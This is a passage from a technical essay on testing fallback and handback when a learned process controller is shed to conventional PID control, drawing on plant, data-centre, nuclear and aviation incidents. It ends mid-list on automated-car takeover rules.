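1. On a simulator, run the controller against a model of the plant and a copy of the base layer's configuration. Simulated sheds cost almost nothing, so engineers can try hundreds of them, at every load and close to every limit.
2. At the factory test, connect the real DCS and the real server to simulated plant signals. This exposes problems such as a shed option that a block doesn't support, or a setpoint that arrives with the wrong status.
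3. On site, first have the controller write back the setpoint already in force, so that a shed changes only the mode. Then let it control the plant and repeat the faults, one group of loops at a time.
4. In service, repeat the faults at fixed intervals.

The site test is still necessary even if the system passes every factory test, because the factory tests can't detect problems in the plant's own equipment, such as a sticking steam valve or a slow network switch.

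### A fault matrix with pass marks

Someone should write down the pass marks before the test. Otherwise any shed that causes no obvious trouble tends to pass.

The matrix below is a worked example for the steam cascade, not a published standard. The learned controller writes the flow setpoint every five minutes, and the idle temperature loop tracks it with a time constant of one minute. The controller also sends a heartbeat every minute with the number of its last finished calculation. The DCS sheds the controller if three minutes pass without a heartbeat or 11 minutes pass without a new calculation number.

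| Fault | Expected mode | Largest jump in flow setpoint | Notification | Time from fault to shed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the controller's program | Flow loop in cascade, temperature loop in automatic | 0.5 points | Alert | 2 to 3 minutes |
| Freeze the answer but keep the heartbeat | Flow loop in cascade, temperature loop in automatic | 0.5 points | Alert | 6 to 11 minutes |
| Cut the network | Flow loop in cascade, temperature loop in automatic | 0.5 points | Log entry, then an alert if the link stays down for 15 minutes | 2 to 3 minutes |
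| Force the thermometer to read 0 °C | Flow loop in cascade, temperature loop in manual | None | Alarm | At most 1 minute |
| Restart the server | Flow loop in cascade, temperature loop in automatic | 0.5 points | Alert | At the first new beat, or 3 minutes at most |
| Switch the controller off just after a setpoint change | Flow loop in cascade, temperature loop in automatic | 0.5 points | Log entry | 1 second |

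The 0.5-point limit leaves a little room above the 0.3-point offset that tracking normally causes in this loop. The slower kind of bump also needs a limit. For example, over the next two hours the temperature could be allowed to go up to half a point outside the range between its value at the shed and the temperature loop's own setpoint.

Some of the times are ranges because a fault can occur at any point between two beats or two calculations. A shed that comes too early also fails the test, because it means someone has set a shorter timeout than the design calls for. It's also worth holding back a single beat to confirm that the controller stays in control.

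During the thermometer test, the flow setpoint can jump to 100% and stay there even though both loops end up in the expected modes. This can happen if the DCS sheds the learned controller before it puts the temperature loop in manual. The temperature loop reads the same thermometer, and with a gain of 2, a false drop of 50 points adds 100 points to its output. A tester who checked only the modes would miss the fault.

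Switching the controller off just after a setpoint change exposes a different weakness, which is that the standby output has not yet caught up. For example, if the controller has just raised the flow setpoint from 62% to 67% and the standby output is still at 62.3%, an immediate shed drops the setpoint by 4.7 points and the loop fails the test. Stopping the program or cutting the network does not reveal this, because the heartbeat timer runs out at least two minutes after the last write, and by then tracking has reduced the gap to less than 0.4 points. Presetting the integral at the moment of the switch fixes the problem.

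Pulling out the network cable tests only the simplest network failure. A second test should block the controller's reads but let its writes through.

### How long a fault can stay hidden

While the learned controller is running, nothing depends on the output of the idle temperature loop. If a technician leaves that loop in manual, or sets a timeout to zero and forgets to restore it, production continues normally and the fault goes unnoticed until the next test or shed.

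A hidden fault is equally likely to appear at any time between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval. If λ is the number of hidden faults a year and *T* is the test interval in years, the share of time in which the fallback wouldn't work is roughly

$$U \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

At an assumed rate of 0.1 hidden faults a year, the chance that the fallback fails when needed is 5% with yearly tests and 0.4% with monthly tests. If the plant needs the fallback twice a year, a handback would fail about once in ten years with yearly tests and about once in 120 years with monthly tests. A plant should replace the assumed rate with the one in its own test records.

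A real shed also counts as a test, but only of the parts it uses. A network link that drops out every day tests the heartbeat timer but never the 11-minute calculation timer. Each row of the matrix therefore has its own test interval, and the rarest faults most need deliberate tests.

Quick tests can find some hidden faults between full tests. If a monthly press of the off switch finds 80% of them and a yearly full test finds the rest, the fallback is unavailable about 1.3% of the time.

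Testing more often eventually stops helping, because tests cause faults too. If one test in 200 leaves a fault that remains until the next test, such as a forced reading that nobody removed, this adds 0.5% to the unavailability at any test interval. The total is then 0.9% with monthly tests and 0.6% with weekly tests, a small gain for more than four times the work.

### Limiting the risk of a live test

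The worst outcome of a live test is usually that the shed doesn't happen. During the frozen-answer test, the plant runs for up to 11 minutes on a setpoint that nobody is correcting. An operator should therefore stand ready to change the mode by hand after a fixed time, say 12 minutes.

The reactor must stay below its temperature limit throughout the test. If its temperature could rise by 0.5 °C a minute, it would gain 6 °C during the 12-minute wait and another 1.5 °C before the cooling stopped the rise. The test is acceptable only if the reactor starts more than 7.5 °C below its limit. If the reactor never runs that far below the limit, the engineer can test that timer with the controller writing back a setpoint known to hold the temperature steady.

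A few other precautions cost very little:

- Choose a steady period with no load change due, and leave all trips and alarms active.
- Stop the counter in software instead of unplugging a cable that other systems share.
- Have a second person confirm afterwards that every forced value is gone and every timeout is back at its normal setting.

A planned server restart is a good time to test the fallback path, since the controller has to come out of service anyway. The test also gives operators practice. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

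### What one chemical plant has published

The fullest public account of a learned controller in a chemical plant is probably the one about a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at an ENEOS Materials plant formerly owned by JSR. A reinforcement-learning controller from Yokogawa moves two of the column's valves directly.

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that engineers trained the controller on a simulator, and that for six months operators reviewed its advice and typed the settings they accepted into the DCS. In early 2022, the controller then ran the column by itself for 35 days. Yokogawa (2022) adds that the team had checked what the controller would have done during past problems and had planned responses to a malfunction.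 After almost a year of further field testing, the two companies announced the controller's formal adoption (Yokogawa, 2023).

These accounts don't give a list of simulated malfunctions, a time to shed, a permitted valve movement or the result of any fallback test. The 35-day (840-hour) run had no manual takeover. This is good evidence for the controller, but the run didn't test the fallback because nobody used it.

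In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say they can "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation". The plant chose this column because neither the DCS nor its advanced control could handle the two valves that the AI now adjusts, so normal operation means adjusting them by hand. Operators used to do this about every 15 minutes, or nearly 100 times a day. The controller has been in use for more than four years, so some operators may never have done this job for a full shift. A useful periodic test would include a few hours of manual operation. The pass mark could be keeping the column level within 5% of its target, as the controller aims to do.

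During the 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they were allowed to stop the AI. A rehearsal beforehand would probably have settled that question.

*Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, sets out quality criteria for this column. The controller's output has to stay within a safe range, its predictions have to be accurate enough, and it has to save energy. No criterion covers handing back control. This omission was reasonable in 2021, when an operator still decided whether to follow each recommendation, but less so once the controller moved the valves itself. Another case in the summary, from ENEOS and Preferred Networks, comes closer to covering this. Its software has to report when the plant is outside the range it was trained on, and the developers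 have to limit how often it fails to do so.

In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), a Yokogawa vice president says that safety rested on existing interlocks and that the company checked the model against a government guideline. The guideline is probably the council's *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021). A Yokogawa manager and a JSR manager on the project had both served on the committee that wrote the guideline, so the check was not entirely independent.

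The commercial cooling trials with Trane tested the handback far more often, because control switched between the two controllers every day. But the switches were planned and both controllers were working, so the trials show little about what happens when one fails.

### Testing the policy, and the fallback with it

Before the site test, someone has to decide whether the learned policy should run. DEPLOY-RL, a method from Jang and colleagues that can approve, reject or abstain, had an overall unsafe approval rate of 4.4% in simulation. The rate was 3.7% on the paper machine (18 sensors and three actuators) and 5.1% on the Tennessee Eastman process (52 measurements, 12 actuators and 21 standard disturbances).

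Much of the reduction in the unsafe rate came from the option to abstain, since the overall rate rose to 16.4% without it. But abstaining is only as safe as the controller that takes over. In the same comparison, the unsafe rate was 22.3% for PID, 18.7% for ordinary predictive control and 11.2% for a more cautious predictive controller. Jang and colleagues use the cautious type as their fallback, with its limits tightened by a further 15%. They don't explain how a rate defined for a population of trained policies applies to a fixed controller, so these numbers should be interpreted cautiously. Still, they are a good reason to run the same stress tests on the fallback as on the policy.

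The paper also reports a "fallback burden" of 11.4%. This equals the share of policies on which the method abstained, so it seems to exclude the rejected policies, which would also keep the plant on conventional control.

The paper reports no test of the handover itself. It states that the fallback takes over within one control cycle, which would be one minute on the paper machine and three minutes on Tennessee Eastman. The stress tests used noise, delays, drift, sticking valves and process disturbances, but none stopped a policy partway through a run.

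An approval also goes out of date as conditions move away from the specification. When Jang and colleagues made conditions differ from the specification by 10%, the share of unsafe approvals rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. With a 30% difference, the share reached 19.4%, and regular recalibration reduced it only to 9.2%.

### Testing again after a change

A change to the model, the DCS, the network or the plant can break a fallback that passed every earlier test. The whole matrix takes time, so it helps to know which parts to repeat:

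| Change | What it can break | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the learned model | Start-up time, memory, size of setpoint moves | Frozen answer, restart, switching off after a setpoint change |
| DCS upgrade or replaced device | Shed options, timeouts, tracking | Every fault, on the affected loops |
| New network switch or route | Length of outages, path of the heartbeat | Network cut in each direction, plus a few weeks of recorded gaps |
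| Modified or fouled equipment | Time available before a limit | Simulated sheds near the limits, then one live shed |

The Yokkaichi column has been through at least two of these changes. Yokogawa describes a new version of the model that went into service in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. The vice president told Hydrocarbon Processing that the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown, possibly a later one. Neither account mentions retesting the fallback.

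Plant staff there are working on another version and say they can return to the current one if the new one fails. This second fallback needs its own test. The current version might no longer suit the column if the equipment has changed by then, and somebody would have to initialize it during a problem. Manual control has to remain available in case that version fails too.

Retests are easy to forget when a model update takes only a few minutes. One safeguard is to send the model's version number with the heartbeat and have the DCS refuse remote cascade unless that number is on a list of tested versions. An engineer adds a version to the list only after it passes the retest.

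## When reversion caused the upset or came too late

Some faults are missed in testing and first appear during a real reversion. The published cases here come from a process plant, two nuclear power stations, several data centres, an air separation plant and a pipeline. None of the accounts mentions a learned controller, but they are relevant because the part that failed was often the fallback or the equipment it ran on, and a plant with a learned controller depends on the same kind of equipment.

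### A fired heater that held the wrong value

In Control, John Rezabek (2024) describes a control loop that nearly burnt out a fired heater during a plant start-up. It was an ordinary base-layer PID loop, not a learned controller. Events went like this:

1. The heater ran on refinery fuel gas, which varied from nearly natural gas to a much richer mixture with ethane, propane and hydrogen in it.
2. The measured temperature rose past the top of its range.
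3. The PID block dropped to manual, its default response, and held its last output.
4. That output supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising.
5. The start-up was keeping everyone busy, so nobody noticed the change of mode.

The loop fell back to an output that was too high, and nobody knew it had fallen back. Either problem alone would probably have been manageable. An operator who saw "manual" on the screen could have cut the fuel, and a lower fallback output would have cooled the heater even if nobody was watching.

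When the fuel's composition changes, the heat supplied changes even if the valve stays still. Propane releases about two and a half times as much heat per cubic metre as natural gas. If a flow of gas supplies 10 MW and the gas then changes to release 25% more heat per cubic metre, the heater receives 12.5 MW with the valve in the same position.

An accurate reading can trigger a shed like this one, because the setting that lets a PID block accept readings beyond the configured range, "Use uncertain as good", is off by default. Rezabek advises checking that setting when replacing a 1999 device with a 2024 model, because the older device would have kept reporting the high temperature as a normal reading. A routine replacement can therefore change how a loop sheds, even if nobody changes the loop's configuration.

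Suppose the configured range ends at 500 °C and the sensor works up to 700 °C. At 510 °C, a loop with the setting off holds its fuel valve where it is. With the setting on, the loop responds to the far too high temperature by cutting the fuel. Above 700 °C, the reading turns bad and the loop drops to manual either way. The setting therefore gives the loop another 200 degrees in which to act, but it doesn't replace a separate high-temperature trip.

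The default guards against sensor failures. If a thermocouple fails and its signal jumps to the top of the scale, a PID loop would cut the fuel to a heater that was working normally. But such a failure usually pushes the signal far enough out of range to be marked bad, so turning the setting on gives up little of this protection. For a heater, it also makes sense to fall back to low fuel when the reading is off-scale high, because overheating may ruin the heater, which is worse than losing some production by running it needlessly cold.

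With a learned controller above the same loop, it could be even harder to notice that the loop was in manual, because the controller would keep writing temperature setpoints that the loop ignored. The loop would also be more likely to shed to manual if the controller ran the heater hotter than the people who configured the range had expected.

### Tokyo, 2019: two fallbacks with one weak point

On 23 August 2019, part of an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in Tokyo overheated. AWS describes the failure in its *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon EBS Service Event* (2019). A control system spread over several host computers ran and optimized the cooling. It communicated with the fans, chillers and temperature sensors either directly or through programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers close to the equipment.

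The control system was moving work away from one of its hosts, which involves exchanging data with the cooling equipment so that the new host knows the current state of the building. A bug in third-party software made this exchange grow until the whole control system stopped responding. AWS had planned for such a failure, and the cooling should have gone to maximum by itself.

| Layer | What it relied on | What happened |
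|---|---|---|
| Another control host | A data exchange with the equipment | The exchange locked up the control system |
| Automatic maximum cooling | Working PLCs | It started in most of the building, but some units shut down instead |
| "Purge" mode, which operators start to blow hot air out | The same PLCs | It failed in the affected areas |
| Manual reset | Staff checking each affected unit | Cooling came back |

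Servers began shutting down at 12:36, and cooling did not return until 15:21, two and three-quarter hours later. By 18:30 most of the affected machines were working again, though AWS had to retire some hardware. Computer Business Review writes that the company had to cut power to the affected areas, but according to AWS's own statement, the servers powered off when they became too hot. If AWS is right, the last layer of protection was inside the servers and did not depend on the cooling system.

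Because of the failure, the smartphone payment service PayPay intermittently could not take payments, and customers of a bicycle-sharing service could neither borrow nor return bicycles (Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency [IPA], 2020). By one count, it affected more than 60 services.

Automatic maximum cooling and purge were nominally separate fallbacks. AWS designed the purge to bypass the control system, and it did, but it still went through the PLCs. If, for example, each fallback fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if a locked-up PLC causes every failure of either one, both fail together once in 100 attempts, and the purge adds no protection.

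Operators also lost most of their view of the cooling equipment, because that information came through the failed system. Staff therefore had to investigate each unit by hand, and they discovered the unresponsive PLCs only while doing so. A shed alarm that runs on the supervisor's own server would have the same weakness.

AWS disabled the type of failover that had triggered the bug and trained local staff to recognize and reset the fault. It also started changing the air handling units so that the purge bypasses the PLCs, as in its newest buildings. The last change is the most convincing, because the purge will then work whatever caused the lock-up. But AWS doesn't mention a similar change for automatic maximum cooling. If a PLC locks up again, that mode may still not start, and someone would have to notice and press the purge button.

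An ordinary test could easily have missed this. If testers had stopped the control system while every PLC was healthy, maximum cooling would presumably have started everywhere and the building would have passed. They needed to stop a PLC and the control system together.

### Browns Ferry, 2006: when the network stops the base layer

Network traffic can stop local controllers even when the supervisor is not at fault. On 19 August 2006, Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant lost both pumps that recirculate water through the reactor core. High power with low flow can make this type of reactor unstable, so the operators shut the unit down by hand, as their procedures required. NRC (2007), an information notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains what they found afterwards.

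Each pump had a variable-speed drive, and the microprocessors controlling the drives had stopped responding. A controller for the equipment that purifies the plant's condensate had failed at the same moment, although it was dual redundant. All of these controllers were on one plant network. On a basic network like this, every device has to read each broadcast message, including those meant for other devices, so a flood of messages can slow a controller down or lock it up. Tests at the site confirmed that the existing 10-megabit network could carry enough traffic to stop the drive controllers.

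The operators switched the control power off and on, reset the controllers and restarted the drives. Nobody established where the traffic had come from. The failed condensate controller might have produced it, but the manufacturer's information suggested that the traffic had more likely made this controller fail too. In a letter to Congress, NRC (2007) ruled out a cyber attack on the grounds that the control network had no physical or electrical connection to networks reaching outside the plant. The letter also confirmed that every safety system worked as designed.

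A shed timer that runs inside a field device protects the plant when the supervisor stops communicating, but if the device locks up, the timer may stop too. Having two controllers didn't help at Browns Ferry because the same flood of network traffic reached both. In Tokyo, too, excessive communication came just before the control system and some of the PLCs stopped responding, though AWS was still investigating how the two were connected.

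Before restarting Unit 3, the plant disconnected that unit's drive controllers from the network, and it did the same on Unit 2. It then developed firewalls that limit which messages can reach the drive and condensate controllers. A controller that a learned supervisor has to write to can't stay disconnected, so limiting its incoming traffic is the realistic protection. A burst of traffic would also be a useful addition to the fault tests, run on spare equipment rather than the running plant. For example, a restarted learned controller might request every measurement in the plant at once and keep repeating the request if replies are slow.

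### Backup power and a cooling tower

Like a fallback controller, backup power has to start on demand, and it can fail in similar ways. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2, Amazon EBS, and Amazon RDS Service Event* describes an outage in the EU West region in which a transformer failure cut off the electricity supply and a PLC failed to connect some of the backup generators. In Sydney, severe weather cut the power to several AWS buildings. AWS reports that the backup arrangement in one of them didn't work as designed, and a significant number of customers' virtual machines lost power.

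After another transfer failed during a thunderstorm in Virginia on 29 June 2012, AWS (2012) loosened the check that decides whether generators are ready to take the load. It also added staff who could switch the load by hand before the batteries ran out. Loosening the check was reasonable here, though it is usually the riskier fix, because once the batteries are running down, a generator with slightly unsteady voltage may be better than none. The same applies to handing control back to a conventional controller. Strict entry conditions are sensible for returning control to the learned controller, but if the fallback has them too, the plant may end up with no controller.

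Repairs can also stop equipment that was still working. One of the cooling towers for a supercomputer at the Tokyo Institute of Technology had been out of service since a fault on 9 September 2019. Ten days later, as Tokyo Tech (2019) reports, staff were working to restore it when every cooling tower and all the compute nodes stopped. The staff traced the problem to a damaged relay circuit for a pump on the tower under repair. They replaced the relays on all three towers and restarted only the two that had been running before. The nodes were back at 10:00 the next morning, almost 20 hours after they stopped.

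The supercomputer had been running adequately on two towers for ten days. The attempt to return to normal caused the longer interruption, and leaving the third tower off until later was a sensible response. Similarly, a plant that is stable on its base layer can wait for a convenient time to put the learned controller back.

### Hatch, 2008: a software update and a real loss of water

People often cite the shutdown of Unit 2 at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia as a false trigger. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) gives the usual version. On 7 March 2008, an engineer installed an update on a computer in the plant's business network. The computer collected chemical and diagnostic data from a control system, and the new software synchronized the data on both machines. When the computer rebooted, it reset the data on the control system. Safety systems registered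 the missing data as a drop in cooling water and shut the reactor down for 48 hours.

But the water really did fall. The entry for that day in NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) says that the unit lost its feedwater, the supply that replaces the water the reactor boils off. These are the levels it gives, measured from the zero mark on the plant's instruments:

| Water level | What happened |
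|---|---|
| 3 inches above zero | The reactor shut down automatically |
| 35 inches below | Two emergency systems started pumping water in |
| About 60 inches below | The level reached its lowest point |
| About 150 inches below | Top of the nuclear fuel, which stayed covered |

Both accounts could be partly right. The plant filed its notification within three hours, while the cause of the feedwater loss was still under investigation, and Krebs wrote three months later with an explanation from the utility. The reset may have disturbed a controller that the feedwater supply depended on, which then cut off the water. In that case, the false data affected ordinary plant control, and the safety systems responded correctly to an actual shortage. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the safety systems misread missing data, they need a better check on their inputs. If an ordinary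 controller acted on the reset values, that controller needs the check, and making the shutdown system less sensitive would be dangerous.

The utility's technicians already knew about the two-way communication between the networks but hadn't yet corrected it. The engineer who installed the update didn't know that rebooting one machine would reset the other. Afterwards, the plant physically removed the connections between the affected servers. Krebs quotes the control-system consultant Joe Weiss, who estimates that replacement electricity for such a shutdown costs about $1 million a day, or roughly $2 million for 48 hours.

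The flow from one of the backup emergency pumping systems also oscillated until the operators switched it to manual control. A standby controller that holds the right output while idle can still control the plant poorly once it takes over, which is a good reason to continue tests past the switch itself.

### Missing settings that turn into numbers

A reset that replaces real data with default values is dangerous because a default can look like an ordinary number. This happened at AWS in Seoul on 22 November 2018, although the failure involved computing capacity and not plant control. A configuration update accidentally deleted the setting for the minimum number of healthy servers in a group that looked up internet addresses. The software used a very low default instead and let the number of working servers shrink. Address lookups began to fail at 8:19.

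Engineers received an alert two minutes later, found the cause at 8:48, and took another 15 minutes to stop more servers from dropping out. Restoring the capacity took until 9:43, so finding and stopping the fault took slightly more than half of the 84 minutes.

AWS responded by checking that new settings make sense before applying them, and by limiting how much capacity the software can remove in an hour. A base layer could use both protections. Suppose an update to the learned controller's interface software deletes the stored fallback for the chilled-water setpoint. The DCS should reject the blank value and keep the old one. If it reads the blank as 0 °C anyway, the slow ramp that protects the chillers also gives an operator time to notice the error.

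### When control came back too late

At Hatch, the water level fell about another 25 inches after it reached the point at which the emergency pumps start. The designers had left plenty of margin for this, since about 90 inches of water still covered the fuel when the level was lowest. A trigger needs such margin because conditions can keep worsening after it acts.

Operators had much less margin at the air separation plant in Nanjing, where they took over from a predictive controller that was acting on a false measurement. The alarm that prompted them to step in was set only five percentage points of argon above the level at which production had to stop, and the argon content fell to that level. The alarm worked as an alarm, but it was a poor trigger for taking back control because it detected the damage rather than the faulty calibration causing it. Comparing the suspect measurement with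 related ones might have exposed the error while the argon was still normal.

The worst outcome among these cases was the rupture of a fuel pipeline near Bellingham, Washington, in June 1999, which killed two children and an 18-year-old and injured eight other people. Krebs writes that a computer failure just before the accident had locked out the central control room, so technicians couldn't relieve the pressure. This account is only a few lines in a newspaper, which isn't enough to tell how much an earlier handover would have helped or what other faults contributed. But the case shows why manual control is a poor fallback if the operator's commands have to pass through the computer that has failed.

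In Tokyo, the staff tried to take over soon enough, but the equipment didn't respond to the purge command. AWS says that with new training, the staff could now reset the system before customers notice. It doesn't say how long after the loss of cooling the first server shut down, so outsiders can't judge how realistic this is.

### How far these cases generalize

These incidents became public for different reasons. The two nuclear plants had to report theirs. AWS publishes post-event summaries for major events that affected its services, so a cooling fallback that failed without disturbing customers wouldn't normally appear there. The fired heater incident is known because an engineer described it in a magazine column, without naming the plant or giving a date. Weiss told Krebs that other industries have probably had events like the one at Hatch but don't make them public. That's a reasonable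 guess, though he advises companies on control-system security and so has an interest in people believing it.

We therefore can't calculate how often a fallback fails, because hardly anyone publishes the number of successful fallbacks. AWS says that maximum cooling worked in most of the Tokyo building, a rare report of success, but it gives no count of units. The proportions among these cases also tell us little about how common each type of failure is. Shared networks and locked-up controllers are common among them, perhaps because they cause outages large enough to report. A loop that holds an outdated setpoint for a week wastes energy but is unlikely to be reported.

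Early accounts can also be wrong about the cause. AWS published its first summary of the Tokyo failure two days after it happened, while still working with the vendors to understand the bug. The Hatch notification gives no cause, and the later newspaper story conflicts with it on whether the water level really fell. It would be unwise to base a detailed design rule on any one of these accounts.

The evidence on learned controllers is even more limited. The trials with Trane included times when a learned controller was actually removed from control, but Luo and colleagues reported these mainly to explain how the system worked, not as case histories of plant upsets. The faults most specific to learned controllers, such as a recurrent network that returns with an outdated memory, don't appear in any of the incidents above.

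The cases support fairly well the narrower claim that local controllers, networks, status settings and stored defaults can all fail in ways that disable a fallback or make it harmful, and that a neural-network supervisor does not make them more reliable. Before installing one, a plant engineer could start by tracing every route from the shed command to the valve, including the manual route, and marking each device that appears on more than one route.

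## What aircraft and automated cars show about handing back control

Investigators have reconstructed aircraft handbacks second by second, and researchers have timed many drivers taking over from automated cars. Nobody has published comparable evidence for process plants. Only some of the aircraft and car evidence applies to plants, because a pilot or driver usually has to take over, whereas most plants can hand control to PID loops.

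### How an autopilot hides a growing imbalance

Suppose ice slowly builds up on an aircraft's right wing. The autopilot keeps the wings level by turning the control wheel a little further to the left every minute. The aircraft flies straight, and the main instruments look normal.

The wheel position now holds a correction, much as the integral term in the heated tank's controller holds the right valve opening. If the autopilot disconnects, the wheel moves back towards the centre and the aircraft rolls to the right. A standby PID loop avoids this kind of bump by tracking the value in use, which a pilot whose hands are off the wheel has not been doing.

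The US aviation regulator's guidance, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (FAA, 2014), says that autopilots have worked at the limit of their authority for long periods without the crew knowing. It lists uneven icing, unbalanced fuel and unequal engine thrust as possible causes. The autopilot is working normally in these cases, so a check for autopilot faults would find nothing.

### What the rules allow at a disconnect

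The American rule for airliner autopilots, eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, limits the "transient" when an autopilot disengages. This means any disturbance that the crew's inputs and the surrounding conditions don't explain, which is close to the definition of a bump. The limit depends on the conditions:

| Conditions | Examples from the guidance | Largest transient allowed |
|---|---|---|
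| Normal | Moderate turbulence, most icing | Minor: no significant loss of safety margin, and well within the crew's abilities |
| Rare or abnormal | Severe turbulence, uneven icing, a failed engine | Significant: possibly some non-fatal injuries, but recovery must not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength |

The rule doesn't set a limit in degrees of bank or feet of altitude, so deciding what counts as minor takes judgement. Engaging the autopilot must also cause no more than a minor transient.

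After the autopilot disconnects, each pilot must get a visual warning and a sound that is distinct from every other cockpit warning. According to FAA guidance, this is because a pilot has to take control immediately. Losing automatic thrust control requires only a caution, a lower level of alert.

The guidance also calls for an alert before a dangerous disconnect ("bark before bite"). If the autopilot is holding a large sustained correction, the alert should come early enough for the crew to take hold of the controls and disconnect the autopilot themselves. The FAA prefers the autopilot to stay engaged in the meantime, because disconnecting it at once would leave the pilot to counter the whole imbalance without warning.

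Certification tests also allow for slow reactions. After recognizing a failure, the test pilot waits three seconds in cruise before starting to recover, and one second during manoeuvres and on most of the approach. Recognizing a sudden failure normally takes at least another second, so in cruise the aircraft has to tolerate about four seconds without a response. A slow failure can take much longer to notice, especially if the aircraft is drifting sideways.

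Two accidents illustrate a different hazard, a pilot working against an autopilot that is still engaged. Federal Register (2004), the proposal for the present rule, describes a China Airlines crash at Nagoya in 1994. The crew tried to correct the autopilot by hand, and the resulting out-of-trim condition contributed to the accident. AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) describes another case. The system that gives the controls their feel failed, a pilot then pulled back on the controls before disengaging the autopilot, and seven passengers died.

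Under the current rule, an autopilot may not create a potential hazard when the crew overpowers it. The guidance is that it should disengage if a pilot pushes hard enough to show a clear intention to take over. On some aircraft, 25 pounds of force is enough, except during an approach. A gentler push must not create a hazard either, for example by making the automatic trim build up an opposing correction that takes effect when the autopilot disengages.

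### China Airlines 006: 67 seconds at the limit

On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The thrust from the other engines turned the aircraft to the right. The autopilot could use the ailerons and spoilers on the wings to resist this, but not the rudder. NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives the following sequence from the flight recorder:

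| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:05 | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | Still near the limit | Wings level, rolling right |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | About 20° left, captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

For about the first minute, the wheel position was almost the only sign in the cockpit that control was getting worse, because the bank hardly changed while the autopilot used up its authority. The attitude display then showed the roll, but the captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed. He disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. He said he knew the aircraft had banked to the right, but the NTSB thought he hadn't realized how far.

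The disconnect made things worse because the wheel returned to the centre within three or four seconds, removing the remaining correction. The captain then became disoriented. Ten seconds after the disconnect, the wheel was turned 59° to the right, which was the wrong direction. The aircraft rolled completely over and fell more than 31,000 feet before he stabilized it. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

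The loss of control began before the disconnect. By then the aircraft had been rolling past wings-level for 52 seconds, and the autopilot was already at its limit and couldn't have stopped it. The NTSB named the captain's distraction and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The procedure in his training manual was to correct with the rudder, centre the wheel and then disconnect. If he had done that three minutes earlier, the handback would probably have been uneventful. The same engine had lost power on two previous flights, and both crews had restarted it at a lower altitude and carried on.

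### American Eagle 4184: the disconnect as a symptom

On 31 October 1994, an ATR 72 turboprop crashed in Indiana, killing all 68 people on board. It had spent 24 minutes in a holding pattern with its flaps extended, at times flying through freezing drizzle and rain (NTSB, 2022). A ridge of ice formed in front of the ailerons without the crew knowing, behind the inflatable boots that remove ice from the wing.

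The crew then retracted the flaps and began to descend. As the wing met the air at a steeper angle, the airflow separated ahead of the ailerons. Air normally pushes an aileron back towards neutral, but now it pulled the aileron away, and this rapid movement made the autopilot disconnect. According to AOPA's *Wx Watch*, the aircraft rolled 77° to the right, the pilots corrected the roll, and a second, more violent roll followed.

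The aileron moved before the autopilot disconnected, so the disconnect did not start the roll. It did leave the pilots to deal with the roll by hand, without preparation. NTSB (2022) found that holding the wings level initially took 60 pounds of force on the wheel, more than twice the force that disengages some autopilots. An alert for a sustained correction might not have helped much here, because the aileron moved so suddenly.

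American and French investigators disagreed about the deeper cause. The NTSB emphasized the aileron behaviour, and said that the accident might not have happened if the FAA had acted more positively on icing recommendations from 1981. France's accident investigation bureau blamed the crew for not leaving the icing conditions, and said the airline had warned its crews that the autopilot might disconnect and the aircraft might roll in severe icing (BEA, 2022). On either account, a smoother disconnect would not have fixed the problem, because the aircraft's response to its controls had changed, as a plant's does when a valve sticks or a cooling surface fouls.

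### Air France 447: a small bump and a large change

Air France 447 is probably the best-known autopilot disconnect. The BEA's 2012 final report explains that ice crystals blocked the Airbus A330's airspeed probes over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The aircraft wasn't badly out of trim, and it rolled a few degrees to the right, which a pilot could correct.

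The flight controls also changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from about 35,000 to 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The crew never recovered, and all 228 people on board died. The airspeed readings were invalid for less than one minute of the sequence, which lasted less than four and a half minutes.

The disconnect surprised the crew and left them flying by hand at high altitude without reliable airspeed readings, which they had little practice doing. Holding a normal pitch and thrust until the readings returned would have kept the aircraft from stalling. The danger came from what the pilot did after the disconnect, so this design could have passed a test of the disconnect transient alone.

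The flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer, disappeared and came back several times during the emergency. The BEA considered it possible that the display's commands had encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. A learned controller running in shadow mode could mislead an operator in a similar way, so after a shed caused by bad data, it would be sensible to keep logging its recommendations but hide them from the operator.

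### How an automated car asks for help

In a car with driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. With conditional automation, the driver may stop watching but has to take over on request.

UN Regulation 157 covers the second group, specifically automated lane keeping on motorways. The original version, in force since January 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Amendments adopted in 2022 raised this to 130 km/h and permitted automatic lane changes. The handback works like this:

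1. The car issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, and keeps driving.
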